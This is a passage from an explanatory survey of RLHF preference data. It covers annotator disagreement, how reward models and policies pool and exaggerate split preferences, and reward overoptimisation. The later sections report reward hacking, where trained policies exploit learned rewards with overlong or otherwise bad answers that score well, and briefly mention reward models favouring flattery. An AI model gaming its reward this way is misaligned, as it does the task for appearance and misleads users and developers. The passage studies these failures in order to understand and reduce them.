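Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. On 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, at least one annotator thought one answer was significantly better while another thought the same of the other answer.

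The share of diverging pairs depends on how many people judge each one. If every annotator independently had a 10% chance of picking the less popular answer, three annotators would split on 27% of pairs, four on 34% and ten on 65%. MultiPref had four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 had three to five, so their shares are only roughly comparable.

To find out why annotators' preferences diverged, the researchers sorted a sample of these pairs into ten categories. The table groups the clearest examples under four sources and, for each source, shows how frequent the most relevant category was among diverging pairs.

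| Source of disagreement | Example | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | A user asks how to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. | Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Underspecified requests | A user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer describes the server, and the other shows a database prompt. | Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
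| Taste in style or length | A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53. | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Conflicting values | A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea, and the other lists some. | Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |

Taste also covers format (20% and 32%), style in creative writing (14% and 22%) and how technical an answer is (10% in both). The percentages in the full list add up to more than 100 because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons.

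The first source, errors, can include judgments that are not mistakes. An annotator who missed the false claim about the sieve made a mistake, but one who noticed it and still found the answer more useful did not, and either could produce the same disagreement.

From this analysis, Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' own leanings rather than error. Their method favours that conclusion because they assigned the causes themselves and had no category for an annotator who misread the question or clicked carelessly. Almost any two answers also differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement can usually find one. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

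Comparing agreement across different questions gives better evidence that people weigh helpfulness and safety differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% on which they preferred overall. Two people can agree that one answer is more helpful and the other safer, then choose differently because one of them cares more about safety, and their overall preferences alone won't show what they agreed on.

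### Larger and more varied samples

InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and linked each rating to a profile of its rater. The crowdworkers came from 75 countries, though the sample leans towards White and Western people. Participants wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversies, and rated up to four answers from a pool of 21 models.

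PRISM records what each participant preferred on topics where people are likely to disagree. It can't supply an agreement rate, because only one person rated the answers to each prompt. It also provides little evidence about disagreements over length, the most common category in the table, because the models were instructed to stay under 50 words.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that lets researchers compare annotators on the same prompt. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The full dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators also explained their choice for 44% of comparisons.

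Before building it, the same team surveyed nationally representative samples from the five countries, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer. The other three were hand-picked, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one from in between. One dimension ran from secular to traditional values, and another from personal autonomy to economic and physical security. People's average choices varied widely within every country. Some of that spread would appear even if everyone had chosen at random, because each person's position is based on only about 14 choices across the two dimensions.

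The language models varied much less. When 21 of them answered the same requests in English, their positions fell almost entirely on the secular and autonomy side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. This matters for agreement rates because annotators mostly compare answers written by models. Suppose a grieving user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, annotators may agree on the best one even though they would disagree if a religious reply were included.

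Only 15% of sets of four answers generated in the ordinary way contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security. Asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values raised those shares to 60% and 53%. Community Alignment uses this method, so its annotators could disagree about values as well as wording. For that reason alone, any agreement rate from Community Alignment would probably be lower than one from an ordinary dataset.

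A forced choice can also create disagreement where people would accept either answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark answers as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia itself was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. An annotator could reasonably accept both dates but would have to pick one in a forced choice.

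On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support. Picking a single winner for each prompt made the answers labelled A look far more popular than those labelled C, with 57 wins to 14, but A had majority support on 79 prompts and C on 73.

That 79% is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if each acceptance were independent with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-supported answers. The study also can't show that different ethnic or regional groups accepted the same answers, because Chua and colleagues assigned participants to prompts at random without balancing the groups. It does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which comparisons can't record.

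### Noise or information?

The case for treating disagreement as noise is clearest when a question has a right answer. If each annotator independently identifies the better answer 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, and a vote of five about 94%. Extra labels reduce the error as long as annotators don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Filtering out disagreement can also produce a reward model that does better on standard tests. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 70B and used the RewardBench benchmark to test how often they scored the better of two answers higher. Training on the filtered HelpSteer2 dataset gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset. HelpSteer2 also had answers from newer models and detailed scores instead of simple choices, so filtering can't explain the whole difference.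 RewardBench treats one answer in every pair as correct, so it can't show whether the discarded annotations contained legitimate differences of opinion.

Averaging makes less sense for the other sources of disagreement. When a request is unclear, a split verdict is a sign that the model should perhaps ask what the user meant. When people want different lengths, the majority's choice is simply wrong for the minority. With conflicting values, a majority vote settles a moral question by counting whoever happened to be hired. (What pooling such verdicts does to the learned reward is a separate matter.)

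Noise and settled differences can produce the same agreement rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B but picks B by mistake 16% of the time, two people will agree on 73% of such pairs. If nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people always prefer A and 16% always prefer B, two people chosen at random will also agree 73% of the time.

Asking the same people again would separate these cases. In the first, each person would repeat their own verdict only 73% of the time. In the second, they would always repeat it. More generally, let $p$ be the probability that a particular person picks A on a given pair. If repeated verdicts are independent, then

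$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between people} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where the variance is taken across people. A gap of zero means that everyone has the same tendency and disagreement is random. The larger the gap, the more people differ from one another in a lasting way.

This test can make people look more consistent than they are, because they may remember their first answer. Someone who holds the same false belief on both days will also repeat the same wrong verdict. Repeating the question therefore helps separate stable judgements from unstable ones, but it doesn't show whether a stable judgement reflects a value or a mistake.

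*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, brought back 530 participants after two years. When they reread their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. They also talked to four models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and ranked the models. The two methods gave the same top choice only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This suggests that people's general wishes are more stable than their judgements of particular answers, although the study didn't test those judgements by repeating the same question on a later day. A good part of the disagreement between annotators could come from this inconsistency rather than from different values.

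Kirk and colleagues also compared a model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings with one adjusted to each participant's own ratings. In a blind choice among four models' first replies, people picked the personalized model 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The small gain could mean that people's lasting tastes differ little, or that PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person is too few to learn them.

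Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label each, so OpenAI could not have looked for any of these patterns in them. A pair that annotators would have disagreed about looks the same in the data as one they would all have agreed on. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that more labels could have shown where contractors disagreed, and therefore where one model was unlikely to suit them all. They add that even with more labels, the average preference may not be the right target. They suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when the text particularly affects that group.

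## What one reward score can carry when people disagree

A reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked for it or who judged it, so when annotators disagree about two answers, a single pair of scores has to represent all of them. This limits how often the model can correctly predict any one annotator's preference and affects which answers the trained policy gives.

### The limit on accuracy

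Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would pick the more popular of two answers. Anyone predicting a new annotator's verdict, knowing the pair but not the annotator, does best by always naming the popular answer, and is right with probability $p$. Two annotators chosen at random agree with probability $a$, where

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair was equally contested, $a$ is 0.73 and $p$ is 0.84 for each pair, so the best predictor gets 84% of new verdicts right. But annotators could also reach 73% agreement by being unanimous on 46% of pairs and splitting evenly on the other 54%, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. The best predictor would then be right on all the unanimous pairs and half the time on the others, for an overall accuracy of 73%.

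Every other mixture falls between these two figures, because $p$ rises more and more slowly as $a$ rises. For a fixed average agreement, the best accuracy is therefore highest when all pairs are equally contested and lowest when every pair is at one extreme or the other.

A reward model that predicts 73% of fresh verdicts might therefore be perfect or 11 points short of perfect, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. It might also match annotators better than they match each other, because it can always predict the majority's choice, while a real annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority. The limit applies only to individual verdicts. If a benchmark keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, a model can score 100% on it while getting every dissenting verdict wrong.

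Zhang and colleagues, who traced the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also tested reward models on the two datasets. Standard models matched between 64% and 68% of individual verdicts, but the upper limit for such contested data is well below 100%.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, but the size of the gap between the two scores could show how people split. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split corresponds to a gap of 0 and an 84–16 split to a gap of 1.65. In practice, the gap is a poor guide to disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a pair of answers that strongly divided annotators had a smaller gap than a pair they agreed on. The rate for standard models was between 40% and 49%, below the 50% expected by chance. Developers usually train on the majority's choice, which removes the split from the data, but training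 on every annotator's choice did not solve the problem.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Even if a reward model recorded every split correctly, the next stage of training would exaggerate it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the best policy for a prompt with two possible answers when a share $p$ of raters prefers A:

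$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted gap between the answers' scores is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The solution divides that gap by $\beta$ and exponentiates the result. If 60% of people prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1 they become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, so a policy whose reference model favored neither answer gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, and smaller values favor A even more.

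The proposition assumes that the reward model matches the split exactly and that training reaches the optimum. With more than two answers, the preferences must also fit a Bradley–Terry model.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggeration, like a majority vote, helps when the minority's judgments are mistakes. It does harm when that 40% really want something else.

Their remedy, soft preference learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with strength $\beta$, still keeps the policy near text that the reference model finds likely. The other, with strength $\alpha$, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The best policy becomes

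$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. With a neutral reference model and $\beta$ still at 0.1, raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers A's share in the example from 98% to 88%. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 lowers A's share to 60%, the same as among the raters.

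Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next token but soon produces nonsense. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO at higher temperatures on all nine combinations of variety and quality measures. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, it outperformed DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts. Ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium problems, and quality eventually fell as variety increased. (How much variety preference training removes in practice is a separate question.)

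Matching the raters' proportions can satisfy fewer users than favoring the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of users want answer A and 40% want B, each user receives one reply, and the model can't tell who wants which. A policy that gives A 60% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of users, while the sharpened policy satisfies almost 60%. Variety helps people who can draw several answers and choose among them, as in the mathematics test, but it doesn't replace knowing what a user wants when that user reads only the first reply.

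### How pooling can reverse a majority

With three or more answers, pooling can also change which one ranks first. For example, the grieving user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," might have three candidate replies. A is secular, B is religious, and C is a clumsier religious reply. Sixty percent of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want a religious reply, so they rank B first, then C, then A. The table shows how often each reply wins.

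| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons scores B about 0.31 above A. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although B loses 60% of those comparisons. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the optimal policy gives B about 95% of the time. Without C, A would win 60–40, so adding a reply that nobody ranks first changes the winner.

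The Borda count is an old voting rule equivalent to ranking candidates by their average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers as the Borda count would. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

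They prove it for any hidden context, meaning information that affects a verdict but that the reward model doesn't receive. Examples include the annotator's identity, a passing lapse of judgement, and the instruction the annotator was following, such as to judge helpfulness or to judge harmlessness.

Whether the Borda count picks the right reply depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. Suppose a 60% majority values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B is a good compromise, averaging 9.4 to A's 6. If instead the majority values B at only 1, and the minority values C at 9 and A at 8, A averages 9.2 and B 4.6. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the Borda count picks B both times. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the order of the replies by average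 value.

The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a nuisance and 10 to the other 20%. Including it is worth 1.2 per user on average, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the optimal policy leaves it out more than 99.999% of the time.

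Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning ranks answers by average value if hidden context only adds random noise of the same kind to every answer, under mild conditions on the noise. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

The Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. In the grief example, a supporter of A can help A win by claiming to prefer C to B. If about a third of A's supporters do this (a little over 20% of all annotators), B's average falls below 60% and A wins. Annotators would have to understand the rule and care about the outcome, which is more plausible for users rating a public chatbot than for contractors paid by the task.

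### How much a shared policy can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far pooling preferences can lower the average value users get from a model. It assumes that each user assigns every answer a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, and picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$. The larger $k$ is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. At $k=5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

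Distortion is the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A value of 1 means nothing is lost. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At $k=5$ this is about 2.5. The proof relies on populations like one in which a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. People in the minority almost always pick A, and people in the majority pick its rival only 62% of the time because their preference is weak, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly against each other, so every comparison looks like a coin toss, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of its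 rivals 0.08.

RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable loss. With no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, its worst case at $k=5$ is above 2.5 and at most 6.4. With a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially with $k$, and DPO has the same problem. For example, suppose annotators nearly always compared A and B each with a third answer, C, that the reference model hardly ever gives. The reward model learns how A and B do against C, and can rank A and B in the wrong order. The limit keeps the policy from moving far enough to produce C, so it has to choose between A and B based on that wrong ranking.

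That failure can occur only when the compared answers are very different from the ones the reference model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the reference model's. InstructGPT was closer to this case, since most of the answers its contractors ranked came from the supervised model.

They show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without a limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in direct comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. In the grief example, with no limit on the policy, it would choose A. These bounds all describe worst cases for a single prompt, so they don't show how much users typically lose.

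Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look at the loss to a particular group. They assume that the population consists of a finite number of groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward, and that training fits one reward to the share-weighted average of their preferences. They then compare the fitted policy with the best one for a single group, judging both by that group's own reward and including the KL penalty. The gap is at least

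$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{D^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population and $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ are positive constants of the model. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. With more, it measures how much further this group is from some other group than anyone else is, and the result applies only if $\epsilon$ is positive. The guaranteed loss is therefore larger for small groups with distinctive preferences, and for weaker KL penalties.

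Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result proves less than its name suggests, because if two groups want incompatible things, any single policy will disappoint at least one of them, however developers combine the data. Their experiment is a better argument against pooling preferences. For film reviews, they set up a majority that cared about positive sentiment and a minority that cared about brevity. A model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews and ignored length. A review can easily be both positive and short, so pooling deprived the minority of something it could have had with little loss to the majority. Because the researchers constructed the groups themselves, the experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure real annotators.

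### Changing the raters and the rule

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. In a regression on the ratings, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

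The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings improved by 3.4 percentage points more on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings beat training on conservatives' by 5.0 points, and training on White participants' ratings beat training on Black participants' by 4.7 points.

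How the ratings were handled mattered more. Ali and colleagues compared keeping every rating with taking a majority vote, averaging the ratings, using one rater's score, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. A five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a choice between two labels did.

Part of the 53% could come from the amount of data, since a majority vote reduces the 5,475 toxicity ratings to at most one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Lower toxicity also makes a model safer but doesn't show that it represents more people's views. The experiment does show that two developers could train noticeably different models from the same data by combining the ratings differently.

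### Ways to preserve more of the disagreement

A developer can train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one (jailbreak rate) and how often it matched annotators' judgments on ordinary prompts (helpfulness accuracy).

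| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The experiments measured only the reward models' preferences, and no policy was trained on them. Judging by the low end could also penalise an answer that a minority badly needs and others dislike.

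These models are only moderately good at detecting disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of training to MultiPref, accuracy dropped to 53%. Their own version, which also uses ties and the strength of each preference, kept accuracy at 66%. It distinguished pairs that people strongly disagreed on from pairs they agreed on 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Another approach is to learn separate rewards for groups or individuals. If half of users want one answer and half want another, any fixed policy satisfies half of them on average, but a policy that receives each user's group as input can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that take account of the groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, the method gives every group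 the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

Developers have to choose the groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to, in training and in use. Smaller groups also require more data. Demographic groups may not be the right ones, because their members disagree among themselves. Ali and colleagues found that agreement on toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

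Modelling each person separately avoids that problem but leaves very little data per person, and personalising models to PRISM's participants brought only a small gain. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that modelling individual annotators of hate speech widened the agreement gap on borderline cases.

A developer that must serve everyone with one policy can protect the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues sort the annotations into groups, fit a reward model to each, and train a policy to maximize the lowest group reward. This gives up some average satisfaction. If 95% of users want only A and 5% want only B, and both groups value their answer equally, the policy gives each answer half the time, and average satisfaction is 50% instead of the 95% it would be if the policy always answered A.

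The method also has to compare rewards between groups, which requires a common zero point. Preference comparisons can't determine that point, and choosing a different one could change which group counts as the worst off.

Finally, developers can settle contested cases with a written rule, such as having the model refuse whenever some annotators think it should, or ask for clarification whenever a request is ambiguous. Such a rule is predictable and open to public criticism, but it disregards the views of everyone who would have decided differently. Ali and colleagues make this objection to Constitutional AI, which they think risks enforcing a narrow set of values.

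Models that follow such rules can also lose points in evaluations. Zhang and colleagues examined cases where annotators had split over whether a model should comply or refuse. A language model judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. They also looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the answer that complied every time. Models that asked what the user meant lost in five of six cases.

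### The case for a single default

A chatbot has to give a first-time user some answer while knowing almost nothing about them. Whatever rule selects that answer gives some people's wishes more weight than others'. Drawing answers at random in proportion to their support is also a rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective implicitly defines a way of making collective decisions. Developers therefore can't avoid using such a rule, though they can choose which one.

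The Borda count is a reasonable candidate for a default. In the grief example it picks the reply that nobody ranks last, and a developer who doesn't know how strongly people feel could defend that choice. A default also does less harm when people would be content with several answers, as the Malaysian participants in Chua and colleagues' study often were. For some contested questions, the default answer can set out more than one view, although that makes it longer, and annotators disagree about length more often than anything else.

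This defence justifies using some rule to pick the default, but it doesn't justify discarding individual verdicts before considering which rule to use. As Chua and colleagues point out, you can't tell from an answer's lower score whether it is wrong or only less popular. A developer that keeps the separate verdicts can still find out, and can try several rules on the same data before choosing one. The argument for a default also applies only while the model doesn't know what the user wants. A user who has asked for a religious reply should get one, whatever most annotators preferred.

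## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a learned reward

A reward model can predict annotators' verdicts well in tests and still reward bad answers when a policy trains on it. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data, which contain the same kinds of answers it learned from. But as the policy changes during training, it produces answers unlike any that annotators judged, and the updates favour whichever of these score highest.

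Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but has an odd feature that earns it the reward model's top score. Only about 0.2% of the held-back pairs would include such an answer, so the reward model could still look excellent in testing. But if a developer samples 1,000 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the feature, in which case the developer will keep a bad answer.

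Overoptimisation means training against a learned reward past the point where true quality stops rising. Researchers often call it reward hacking, although that term also covers other ways of scoring well without doing the task. Overoptimisation can happen even if every label is correct, because a reward model has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. Annotator error is a separate problem, because when people approve a wrong answer or prefer flattery, even a reward model that reproduced their verdicts perfectly would be wrong.

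A programmed reward fails because of a rule that someone wrote. In their work on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, Wang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks only whether a summary stays within 300 words, and so gives full marks to a short but badly written one. A developer can find and rewrite that rule, but a reward model has no such rule to correct.

### How true quality rises and falls

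Measuring overoptimisation takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

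They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so even 1,000 samples give a divergence of only 5.9. These curves fitted the gold scores:

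$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The gold score starts at zero by definition. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The gold score rises faster when $\alpha$ is larger and stops rising sooner when $\beta$ is larger.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples.

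| Samples | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to zero at $d = 12.2$, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

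Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably doesn't hold near the start of training. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

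Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose true quality and the proxy's errors follow independent bell curves of equal width. The proxy would pick the better of two random answers 75% of the time, and only half of any rise in its score would reflect a rise in true quality, but true quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a fall, because an error that shifts every score equally doesn't change how answers are ranked.

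### The limits of a synthetic gold standard

One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, an answer with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 samples, its top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, a drop that looks like overoptimisation. But out of 30,000 samples, its top answer was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions are much noisier than the averages, but the example shows that the gold model can be wrong too.

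The gold model's errors matter because the experiment treats its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The gold model and the proxies were also all versions of GPT-3, so they may make some of the same errors, and a policy that exploited those errors would appear to be improving. With real annotators, quality could start to fall sooner than these curves suggest.

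### Length as an exploited feature

Length is easy to count, so researchers can estimate how much of a reward gain comes from it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic comparisons of dialogue (RLCD). They sorted answers into narrow bands of length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. A gain within a band can't come from longer answers, apart from small differences in length.

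They also trained models using a reward based only on length, with a set target. The last two columns of the table show how often simulated annotators preferred each trained model to the supervised model it started from.

| Data | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
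| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The simulated annotators may also favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the last column. When Singhal and colleagues chose the longest of eight answers from the supervised WebGPT model, it won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length.

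The reward models already favoured length. When researchers balanced the WebGPT training pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the new reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The original had apparently learned little besides length. Longer answers can be more informative, so annotators may have had good reason to prefer many of them. The preference becomes a problem when the policy keeps adding words after they stop helping.

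### DPO has the same fault

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but models trained with it also get worse when optimised past a certain point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments used models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

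With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. Under loose penalties, models often performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once, while the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so length was not the only feature the models exploited.

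The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. It can improve while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. It also doesn't control which other answers gain the lost probability. Rafailov and colleagues explain the deterioration by this lack of constraint. They also found almost no relation between how accurately DPO's implied reward ranked pairs and the quality of the model's summaries.

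### AI judges and written rubrics

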